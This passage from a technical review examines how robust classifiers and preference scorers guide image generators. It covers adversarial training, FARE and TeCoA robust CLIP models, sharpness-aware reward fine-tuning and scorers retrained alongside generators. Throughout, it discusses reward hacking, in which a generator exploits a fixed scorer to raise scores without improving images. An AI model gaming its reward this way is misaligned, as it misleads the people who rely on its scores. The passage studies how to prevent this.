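Much of the classifier's large gain over the uncorrected model at 40 runs disappears when the uncorrected model gets as much computation. At about 50 runs, the classifier is ahead by 0.12 with one flow model and no better with the other. A single correction uses computation more efficiently, bringing the model to roughly the quality that would otherwise take ten more runs with OT-CFM. The corrector is also half the size of the flow model, so counting runs overstates the computation it uses.

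The score model's best FID was lower than the classifier's with both flow models, and combining the score model and classifier brought no further benefit. A single correction with the classifier helped more than one with the score model at every stage of sampling except the last, where the score model did best. Only the score model was tested on ImageNet, at 64 by 64 pixels, where it lowered FID from 17.99 to 15.53. For the lowest final FID, a denoising network seems to be a better source of gradients than a robust classifier.

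*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) aims to guide generation with ordinary, non-robust classifiers, without a specialized classifier or diffusion model. It also describes an earlier compromise that uses a robust classifier to restrict the gradients of an ordinary one, so that any classifier can supply the guidance. The robust classifier only filters the gradients, so it does not need to be trained for the task.

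Both approaches compete with classifier-free guidance, which needs no scorer. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* points out that classifier-free guidance requires the diffusion model to learn the condition during its own training, so a new condition requires retraining. Kawar and colleagues make the same argument for classifiers, since a new category needs only a new classifier. They add that the sampler can combine two categories in one picture by adding their gradients, whereas classifier-free guidance would need to learn every combination.

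These reasons explain why researchers still work on classifier guidance, but the papers do not measure how many image generators use it or compare a robust CLIP with classifier-free guidance. To be useful for ordinary text-to-image generation, a robust CLIP would have to reverse the preference for classifier-free guidance that Nichol and colleagues found with GLIDE. On ImageNet, robustness improved FID by 0.12 points and won 55% of decided answers, which gives little reason to expect such a large change.

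## What does a scorer lose when it is made robust?

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unattacked images. If the same is true of scorers, anyone who wants better gradients must accept a scorer that agrees with people less often. The size of the loss depends on which features the network relied on before adversarial training. In some tasks that people judge by eye, robust networks do better than ordinary ones even without an attack.

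### A problem where no classifier is both accurate and robust

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues construct a simple problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

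Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the average's mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

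An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label, which moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of the average then matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and it is still 95% accurate.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that combine the two kinds of feature. If the clean accuracy, meaning the accuracy on unattacked inputs, is at least $1-\delta$, then

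$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any attacker who can change each feature by at least $2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore keep at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can keep at most 76%. At 95% the limit is 95%, which the strong feature reaches on its own.

In the proof, the attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look exactly like an ordinary input with the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the ordinary input right must therefore get the attacked one wrong. The strong feature is right in 95% of inputs and wrong in 5%, so for each point of clean accuracy the classifier gains on inputs where it is wrong, it loses 19 points of accuracy under attack.

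More training data would not help, because the theorem already allows the classifier to know the distribution perfectly. The result depends on the theorem's other assumptions. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, since otherwise a classifier could be perfect with or without an attack. The attacker must also be strong enough to reverse the weak features. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.06, their average would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, and a robust classifier would still benefit from using it.

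The same paper measures the loss in real networks on CIFAR-10. Each row shows a network trained against one kind of attack and tested with and without it.

| Limit on the attacker during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under that attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 92.20% | |
| 2/255 per value | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 per value | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 per value | 79.57% | 41.93% |
| Euclidean length 0.08 | 91.77% | 84.70% |
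| Euclidean length 0.31 | 88.38% | 68.69% |
| Euclidean length 1.25 | 75.75% | 39.76% |

Training against weak attacks lowered accuracy on clean images by less than half a point, while training against strong ones lowered it by more than 16 points. Training on equal parts ordinary and attacked images recovered some of the loss. At an attack strength of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%. When training data were scarce, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits.

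Ordinary networks show a related pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that the more accurate ones are easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the change to an image needed to fool a classifier is about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%.

### Does the theorem carry over to judging images?

The theorem takes the label as given and assumes that thousands of faint features correlate with it. When the label is a person's choice between two pictures, it depends on what that person saw. An invisible feature, such as a generator's faint trace, can help predict the choice but can't influence it. A robust scorer would lose this predictive information and be less accurate on a test set made with the same generators.

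Nobody knows how much of a preference scorer's accuracy comes from such invisible traces. On Wu and colleagues' test set, HPSv2 agrees with the recorded choices more often than one person agrees with another. The traces could explain part of this gap, but it could also have a harmless cause, since a scorer trained on many people's choices can learn their average taste and predict it better than any single person.

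Robustness may also remove a scorer's sensitivity to details that people can see. A scorer trained with a radius of 4/255 learns to give nearly the same score to two images that differ by 4/255 in every pixel value. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) notes that an attentive user could notice a change of that size. Faint grain in a clear sky can fall within it. A classifier can safely ignore grain when deciding whether a picture shows a dog, but grain affects how good a photograph looks, so an aesthetic scorer needs to take it into account.

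### What robust CLIP models lose

Most scorers are built on CLIP, so the cost of making CLIP robust is a useful guide. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two ways of doing it. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains CLIP's image encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs to the right category names. FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, uses no labels. It trains the new encoder $E$ to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder $E_{\text{orig}}$ gives to the clean one:

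$$\min_E\ \sum_x\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - E_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Both methods continue training an existing CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The table gives the classification accuracy of ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, on ImageNet and its average accuracy on 13 datasets that the extra training did not use.

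| Encoder | Radius in training | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, attack of 2/255 | 13 others, attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

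TeCoA improved on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels, but it lost 13 to 19 points elsewhere. FARE lost 6 points at the smaller radius and 12 at the larger one. Schlarmann and colleagues have an interest in FARE looking better than TeCoA, but their results show a substantial loss for FARE as well.

The averages combine tasks with very different losses. At the larger radius, FARE's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models, from 79.2% to 58.1% on flower species and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs. On STL-10, which has ten everyday categories, it fell only from 99.3% to 96.0%. Robust training seems to harm the ability to tell similar flowers apart much more than the ability to tell broad categories apart. A scorer built on such an encoder might reward a picture of the wrong flower when the prompt names a particular species.

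FARE has an advantage for scorers that already exist. If it moves an image's embedding only a little, every score computed from that embedding also moves little. For the CLIP score with text $c$, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the change is at most

$$\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\lVert E_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert},\ \frac{2}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\right)\lVert E(x)-E_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert.$$

If both embeddings have length 10 and lie a distance of 1 apart, the CLIP score can change by up to 0.2. That guarantee is weak because even good matches score only about 0.3, but the typical change may be much smaller. A linear aesthetic predictor could in principle run on a FARE version of its own CLIP model without retraining. TeCoA does not offer this option because its training controls only the embedding's direction, not its length.

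Scorers that are language models with image input would also lose some accuracy about which objects are in a picture. LLaVA, a model of this kind, receives images through CLIP. On a test of whether it reports objects that are not in the picture, its score fell from 84.5 with ordinary CLIP to 80.8 with FARE at the smaller radius and 76.3 at the larger one. With TeCoA, the scores were lower still, at 75.9 and 72.2.

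Ganz and Elad do not report how much classification accuracy CLIPAG lost.

### Robust networks can agree better with people

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests robust encoders on human judgments of similarity. People saw a reference image and two others, and chose the one more like the reference. The network chooses the image whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's, with no extra training. NIGHTS, one of the two datasets, contains generated images that differ in things like pose, colour and number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs, distorted in various ways. The table gives the share of choices on which the network and people agree. DINO is an image network trained without captions, so TeCoA does not apply to it.

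| Network | Training | NIGHTS | BAPPS | NIGHTS, attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | ordinary | 85.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | FARE | 91.1% | 74.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 91.0% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | ordinary | 87.2% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 90.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 92.3% | 74.1% | 81.9% |
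| DINO, ViT-B/16 | ordinary | 90.2% | 71.5% | 1.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | FARE | 90.9% | 74.4% | 72.2% |

Every robust network matched human judgments of image similarity more often than its ordinary version, even without an attack, but the robust CLIP models classified clean images less accurately. Croce and colleagues suspect that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features and leaves those that carry the content of a picture. They also cite findings that robust networks rely more on shape and ordinary ones more on texture, and people rely mostly on shape. In terms of the theorem, the weak features help predict category labels but are of little use for predicting which images people find similar.

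The robust models' advantage shrank once the networks learned from human choices. After ordinary training on NIGHTS, the three ConvNeXt-B models agreed with people 95.4% (ordinary), 95.3% (FARE) and 95.0% (TeCoA) of the time. Preference scorers also learn from human choices, so this suggests that robustness would neither help nor hurt their accuracy much. On BAPPS, which was not part of this training, the robust models stayed more than three points ahead.

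The extra training used no attacked images, but the model stayed robust. Under attack, the FARE version's agreement on NIGHTS rose from 74.3% to 85.6%. Croce and colleagues speculate that NIGHTS is easy enough for a network to rely on a few robust features. If robustness also survived preference training, a developer could make CLIP robust once and then train it on people's choices in the usual way.

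Some kinds of robustness do reduce accuracy on this task. LipSim, an earlier similarity measure with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, was trained to imitate DreamSim, which agrees with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS. The three versions of LipSim that Croce and colleagues tested reached between 85.1% and 88.5%. Part of that loss may come from LipSim's simpler network.

Judging similarity also differs from judging quality, since a person can correctly say that a blurred photograph resembles the reference and still dislike it. The closest result about a scorer like the aesthetic predictor is for LAION's detector for pornographic images, which is also a small network on top of CLIP embeddings. Croce and colleagues attacked it with changes of up to 8/255, using only CLIP and no knowledge of the small network, and the share of unsafe images it caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. They also built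 detectors that look for the most similar image in a labelled collection. Under attack, the share caught fell from 99.4% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, and from 98.4% to 82.8% with a FARE model. Without any attack, the FARE detector wrongly flagged 7.8% of safe images, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary CLIP detector.

### Learning to classify and learning what images look like

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, also find that training a network only to classify is a poor way to get human-like judgment. They trained joint energy-based models, which treat a classifier's outputs as probabilities of images, instead of using adversarial training. They varied a weight $\alpha$ between two goals. At $\alpha = 0$ the network learns only to classify, and at $\alpha = 1$ it learns only which images are probable. They kept the network design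 and data the same within each test.

Six tests compared the models with people on similarity of image patches, how glossy a surface looks, how answers spread over ambiguous photographs, errors on distorted images, reliance on shape versus texture, and which parts of a picture matter for recognition. The best setting was always between the extremes, at about 0.3 for the informative parts of a picture, 0.8 for ambiguous photographs, and 0.5 to 0.6 for most of the rest.

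That pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the best of the eleven settings fell at random, it would miss both ends in all six tests about 30% of the time. The results between the ends are more convincing. For instance, the maps of informative regions sharpened around the object up to 0.3 and became less focused beyond it. The best setting also varied too much between tests for us to recommend a single value for a scorer. Still, the results fit the design of CLIP-JEM, which combines matching texts to images with learning which images should not score highly.

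### How much robustness is enough?

Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2020 that a network may not need to withstand strong attacks to have useful gradients. Ganz and Elad relied on this result when they limited CLIPAG's attacker to changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1.5. The weaker attacker in the FARE experiments may change all 150,528 values in an image by 2/255, which gives a length of about 3.0. The stronger one may change them by 4/255, which gives about 6.1. CLIPAG was therefore trained against much smaller changes than either FARE model, so it probably lost less accuracy.

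Ganz and Elad also tried a limit of 2/255 per value in short training runs. The images they made with the network were similar in character to those from the Euclidean limit of 1.5, though they found the latter more pleasing. They judged this from example pictures, but the stronger attacker brought no obvious benefit.

Srinivas and colleagues give an informal reason why a little robustness can do little harm to classification. Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but classification needs sensitivity only in the directions that separate real images. A mild penalty therefore mostly removes unneeded sensitivity, while a harsh one starts to remove what classification depends on. This matches their experiments, in which gradients looked most meaningful at moderate robustness.

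The example with 10,000 weak features suggests some caution about training with very small radii. Under attack, the average of the weak features beats the strong feature until the attacker's limit passes about 0.0136, so below that radius the best robust classifier still relies on weak features. A generator trained against this classifier isn't bound by that limit and can shift those features by 0.06 or more. This problem doesn't show up in clean accuracy, so the way to choose a radius is to optimize images against scorers trained at several radii and look at the results.

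### Which scorer makes the better target?

Suppose that in the same example the label records whether people like a picture, that people see only the strong feature, and that a generator starts from a disliked picture. If the scorer averages the weak features, the generator can shift each one by 0.06, and the scorer will then classify the picture as liked 99.87% of the time, although people would see no change. The same shifts have no effect on a scorer that uses the strong feature. To raise that score, the generator has to move the strong feature from −1 to 1, a change that is 33 times as large and visible to people. The strong-feature scorer is therefore the better target, even though it is only 95% accurate and makes about 37 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

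Real robust CLIP models behave similarly. Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image and followed the gradient to raise its similarity to a text. Ordinary CLIP produced mostly noise, while the robust models, which classify ordinary images less accurately, produced recognizable subjects. Accuracy still matters to the extent that the scorer must recognize what the prompt describes. For example, a robust encoder that confuses flower species cannot steer a generator towards the right one.

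These experiments do not test the claim on an aesthetic or preference scorer. Croce and colleagues leave guiding generators and assessing image quality to future work, and Ganz and Elad optimized images against robust CLIP models that had not been trained on human preferences. A direct test would train two versions of HPSv2 on the same human choices, one of them adversarially, and compare their accuracy on held-out choices. It would then fine-tune the same generator against each version and ask people which images they prefer when both fine-tuned generators are the same distance from the base model. Matching the generators by score instead would be unfair because the two scorers would use different scales.

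## Can the scorer be made harder to exploit during fine-tuning?

To limit reward hacking, a developer can build a robust preference scorer or use an ordinary scorer's gradients more cautiously. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kwanyoung Kim and Byeongsu Sim, March 2026) takes the second approach. It treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, in which fine-tuning finds small changes to the images that raise the score sharply without improving what people see. The method keeps the scorer's weights fixed and rewards the generator only for scores that stay high under small changes.

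### Flattening the scorer

For an image $x$ and prompt $c$, Kim and Sim replace the score with the lowest score within a distance $\rho$ of the image:

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta,c).$$

They call this the flattened reward. If an image scores well only because of a fragile pattern, a small change can destroy the pattern, so the flattened reward is low. The average gap between the ordinary and the flattened score is the sharpness:

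$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x,c)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta,c)\Big].$$

Searching for the exact minimum around every image would be slow. Kim and Sim take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x,c)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x,c)\rVert}.$$

If a two-pixel image has an input gradient of (3, 4), the gradient's length is 5. With $\rho=0.01$, the step is (−0.006, −0.008) and the score falls by about $0.01\times5=0.05$. For small steps, sharpness is roughly $\rho$ times the length of the input gradient. Kim and Sim report that this one-step version tracked image quality better than searches with several steps.

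They also perturb the generator's weights. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a general training technique that favours weights whose close neighbours also perform well. The perturbation moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the score of the generated image $x_0$:

$$\epsilon=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r(x_0,c)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta r(x_0,c)\rVert}.$$

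This also changes the image, but only in ways the generator itself can produce. One round of training combines the two perturbations.

1. Draw a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, and generate an image with the current weights $\theta$.
2. Compute $\delta$ from the gradient of the score with respect to the image.
3. Compute $\epsilon$ from the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.
4. Generate the image again from the same noise with weights $\theta+\epsilon$, add $\delta$, and score the result.
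5. Update $\theta$ to raise that score, treating $\epsilon$ as fixed.

Each round takes two image generations and two backward passes, which is roughly twice the work of ordinary reward fine-tuning.

Unlike adversarial training, flattening can only remove narrow peaks, where the score is high at one image and much lower a short distance away. A linear scorer has the same gradient everywhere, so flattening lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the gradient unchanged. The generator could exploit a faint pattern spread over 150,528 pixel values just as before. Even with narrow peaks, a single step may miss the minimum. If the score rises and falls rapidly, the step can land on another slope that is just as steep.

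These peaks must be very narrow. Kim and Sim set $\rho$ to 0.01. If that is the Euclidean length of the whole change and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 image moves by about 0.00001. The smallest step between pixel values in a standard image file is about 350 times larger. CLIPAG's adversarial training allowed changes 150 times as long, on smaller images.

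### The correlation between sharpness and quality

To test their idea, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. During training, they tracked sharpness, which is how steep HPSv2 is around the generated images. They used PickScore and ImageReward in place of human judgments. Both scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

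These correlations are consistent with the theory but do not show that sharpness causes the damage. Sharpness and quality both change as training proceeds, so they could correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. The generator also moves away from the images HPSv2 was trained on, which could separately make the scorer steeper and the images worse. The correlation is weaker with ImageReward, which is the more independent check because it is not built on CLIP.

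### What flattening did to the scores

A better test is to add flattening to existing methods and compare the results. Kim and Sim did this with DRaFT, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune, always training on HPSv2. DRTune computes gradients at only every tenth sampling step and, like ReFL, scores an early estimate of the finished picture.

The table shows their results on HPSv2's test prompts. Each arrow goes from the score without flattening to the score with it. HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2, and its values are multiplied by 100.

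| Generator | Fine-tuning | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 or 0.932 |
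| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| SDXL | none | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| SDXL | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

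Some of the published numbers contradict each other. The paper's main table gives DRTune with flattening an ImageReward of 1.452, but the text and a later table give 0.903, which fits the other results much better. The two values for ReFL also come from different tables. For Stable Diffusion 3, the printed gains in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are copies of those for SDXL. The printed HPSv2.1 gains are 0.86 to 1.54 points over two sets of prompts, but the gains calculated from the scores are only 0.21 to 0.55.

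Flattening raised all three scores in every row, and Kim and Sim found the same on a second set of prompts and on FLUX.1-dev. But the gains on newer generators are small. PickScore is usually reported on the scale used in its preference formula. On that scale, the larger gain on Stable Diffusion 3, 0.08, corresponds to a predicted preference of 52%, and ReFL's gain of 0.42 on SDXL corresponds to 60%.

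There was also little reward hacking to fix. With DRaFT-LV and AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward rose in all four comparisons with the untrained generator, although Kim and Sim say that these methods raised HPSv2.1 while the other scores fell. PickScore fell in three of the comparisons, by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.34, and rose by 0.12 in the fourth. ReFL and DRTune raised all three scores by a wide margin even without flattening. The expected pattern is clearest on Stable Diffusion 3, where ordinary training lowered PickScore slightly in all four comparisons and flattening raised it above the untrained generator's level.

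The rise in HPSv2.1 makes the results harder to interpret. Blocking adversarial shortcuts should make it harder to raise the score that training optimizes, yet flattening raised it further, so flattening may simply have made training more effective. AlignProp's results fit this explanation, since without flattening it barely improved on the untrained generator. It sends gradients back through a random number of sampling steps, and Clark and colleagues found that long paths produce very large gradients that point in poor directions. DRaFT-LV may also have been undertrained here, since it scored 8 points below ReFL but beat ReFL in Clark and colleagues' own experiments. Kim and Sim did not tune the learning rates or training lengths of the methods they compared with.

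Kim and Sim also tested each perturbation alone. Perturbing only the image raised HPSv2.1 by 0.16 to 5.86 points, depending on the method. Perturbing only the weights raised it more for DRaFT-LV, AlignProp and ReFL but slightly lowered it for DRTune. Each perturbation alone also lowered DRTune's PickScore, although Kim and Sim write that each one consistently improved every score. Perturbing the weights is a general way to improve training, so its benefit is only weak evidence about whether the scorer is fragile.

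Kim and Sim tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and describe the method as insensitive to the choice. But for the image perturbation on Stable Diffusion 3, only 0.01 beat ordinary DRTune on all three scores. They also chose this radius using the same test prompts as for the final results, which may slightly inflate those results.

Flattening does not reliably keep the generator close to the base model either. With flattening, the FID between the fine-tuned generator's images and the base model's fell from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL but rose slightly for DRTune, from 88.82 to 92.92.

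Kim and Sim had 17 people judge the images, and they present the raters' preferences in a chart without giving percentages in the text. They say the study is too small for definite conclusions and call it supporting evidence. Most of the evidence for flattening therefore comes from evaluating the results with a different scorer from the one used in training.

### Is a robust preference scorer impractical?

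Kim and Sim chose flattening partly because they consider a fully robust preference scorer impractical. They argue that it would need a very expressive network and a great deal of labelled data, citing theoretical work on what robustness requires. Adversarial training does take more computation than ordinary training, since an attack with five gradient steps adds five passes through the network to each update. Robust networks also usually need more data to do well on new images.

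The experiments on robust CLIP make the task look more manageable. Making CLIP robust took little extra computation, and Croce and colleagues found that it stayed robust after ordinary training on human judgments of similarity. The same steps might work with data on human preferences, though how much accuracy the scorer would lose is unknown.

Large networks and datasets are also available now. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a preference scorer with 27 billion parameters on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from anonymous generators. HPSv2 had about a sixth as many choices. During training they added random noise to the images and randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation, which should make the scorer less sensitive to such details. But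 they did not use adversarial training, and random noise is very unlikely to contain the coordinated patterns that an attack finds.

This scorer did not withstand optimization. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on it alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best of five checkpoints was only about as good as the generator before fine-tuning, winning 50.7% of comparisons with one AI judge and 41.7% with another. The training method uses only scores, not the scorer's input gradient, so adversarial gradients cannot be the whole explanation. The generator also had visible faults. Even after training with additional rewards, it still added unrequested garbled text and drew photorealistic pictures when the prompt asked for an illustration.

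More votes helped when Ban and colleagues combined the scorer with checks on the prompt. They trained the generator with versions of the scorer saved after about 10,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 5.6 million votes, and the resulting generators beat the original in 53.7%, 60.7%, 61.1% and 64.2% of comparisons, respectively. A small robust scorer might therefore lose to a large ordinary one, and a fair test should give both the same data and network.

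Ten searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no paper that adversarially trains an aesthetic or preference scorer and then fine-tunes a generator against it. The searches covered only arXiv, so such work may exist elsewhere. The closest papers address only part of the problem. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) compares defences against adversarial attacks on image-quality scorers. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) defends such scorers by penalizing the length of their gradients, almost exactly what Kim and Sim's sharpness measures. A natural next experiment would be to train a generator against a scorer trained with that penalty.

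Other work uses "robust" more loosely, for methods that don't rely on worst-case changes to the input. *SoliReward* (2025) tries to make a video scorer harder to exploit by changing how people label the videos and by using a training loss that allows ties. Liu and colleagues list ArtifactReward, which queries a vision-language model about visible flaws, among methods that make reward models more robust.

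### Scorers that keep learning

Robustness within a small radius does not address the mismatch between a changing generator and a fixed scorer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking partly to this mismatch. One response is to keep training the scorer on the generator's current outputs.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the scorer harder to exploit by training it alongside the generator, using a method called Adv-GRPO. The scorer learns to tell generated images from a set of better reference images, while the generator learns to produce images that the scorer rates higher. "Adv" stands for adversarial, but the method doesn't use adversarial training, in which the scorer would be trained on images perturbed within a radius. It is closer to CLIP-JEM, which also learns to lower the scores of images it overrates,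 but in Adv-GRPO those images come from the generator being trained.

Mao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO's form of reinforcement learning, using PickScore as the scorer. For each prompt, they made eight reference images with Qwen-Image, a newer generator.

1. Generate 16 images for a prompt and score them.
2. Update the generator as in Flow-GRPO.
3. Compare the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images.
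4. If the generated images score higher, treat this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

The retraining minimizes

$$L(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log R_\phi(x_{\text{ref}})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big],$$

where $R_\phi$ is the scorer's output as a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when reference images score high and generated ones score low. In the vividness example, neon pictures would enter the training data as low-scoring images as soon as the generator started to draw them.

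A second version uses DINO, the image network trained without captions. Mao and colleagues freeze DINO and train a small network on top of it to tell reference images from generated ones, using both the whole picture and random patches. They update this small network ten times for every generator update. A third version rewards correct lettering, measured by a text-recognition program. Mao and colleagues cannot retrain that score because it follows fixed rules, so they add a reward for similarity to the reference images.

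Twelve expert evaluators compared pairs of images on aesthetics, quality and how well each image matched the prompt. Each comparison covered 100 prompts, with three judgments per prompt.

| Scorer in training | Compared with | Criterion | Share preferring Mao and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore, retrained | untrained Stable Diffusion 3 | aesthetics | 72.6% |
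| Text recognition plus similarity | Flow-GRPO with text recognition | aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text recognition plus similarity | untrained Stable Diffusion 3 | match with prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO, retrained | untrained Stable Diffusion 3 | aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO, retrained | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | quality | 66.3% |
| DINO, retrained | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | quality | 93.5% |

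The first row is the most informative because the two generators reached nearly the same PickScore, 22.78 with retraining and 22.82 without. People still preferred images from the generator trained against the retrained scorer, so retraining changed which high-scoring images the generator learned to produce. Kim and Sim's experiments do not include such a comparison.

The figures against the untrained generator, from 72.4% to 77.6%, are each for the criterion on which that version did best. Only the DINO version improved on all three criteria. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the PickScore version still tended to lose image quality compared with Stable Diffusion 3, and that the lettering version lost some aesthetic appeal. The 77.6% comes from the lettering version, whose scorer did not learn during training.

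Training with PickScore also showed the warning sign that Mao and colleagues had defined. The generated images scored higher than the reference images throughout training, so the retrained layers did not catch up with the generator. Some of the improvement may also come from using reference images from a stronger generator, since the scorer pushes the generator towards Qwen-Image's style. However, training directly on the reference images worked less well, and evaluators preferred the DINO version more than 70% of the time on aesthetics and quality.

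*AdaGen* (2026) uses a similar scorer to train a network that chooses settings for image generation. It reports that the network overfitted to fixed rewards, and that this scorer gave a better balance between variety and realism.

Continual retraining can fail as well. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, against a scorer that rates half-finished videos in their compressed form. With a fixed scorer and no constraint on the generator, the score reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos blurred by step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. Retraining the scorer on the generator's current videos helped only for a while. An automatic benchmark rated the amount of motion at 68 before fine-tuning. With retraining, that rating rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20, leaving nearly static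 videos.

Su and colleagues argue that a scorer trained only to separate real videos from generated ones learns to detect signs of generation, which may have nothing to do with quality. Their method, CoRe, therefore also trains the scorer on pairs of real videos, one good and one poor, to rank the good one higher. CoRe stops pushing the generator to raise a video's score once it is as high as a real video's for the same prompt. Further terms in the training objective keep the generated videos close to real ones.

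With these changes, Su and colleagues report an average of 84.05 over six automatic measures at step 600, compared with 81.38 for the untrained generator. Two runs of the full method in their appendix average about 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step, which is no improvement. The difference from the collapsing runs is clearer, since the motion score stayed above 80 in all three results. They do not report human ratings.

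### Blocking known exploits

Developers can also stop the scorer from rewarding flaws they can identify. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their trained generator and wrote checks for its two recurring faults, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. A vision-language model applies each check only to prompts where the fault matters.

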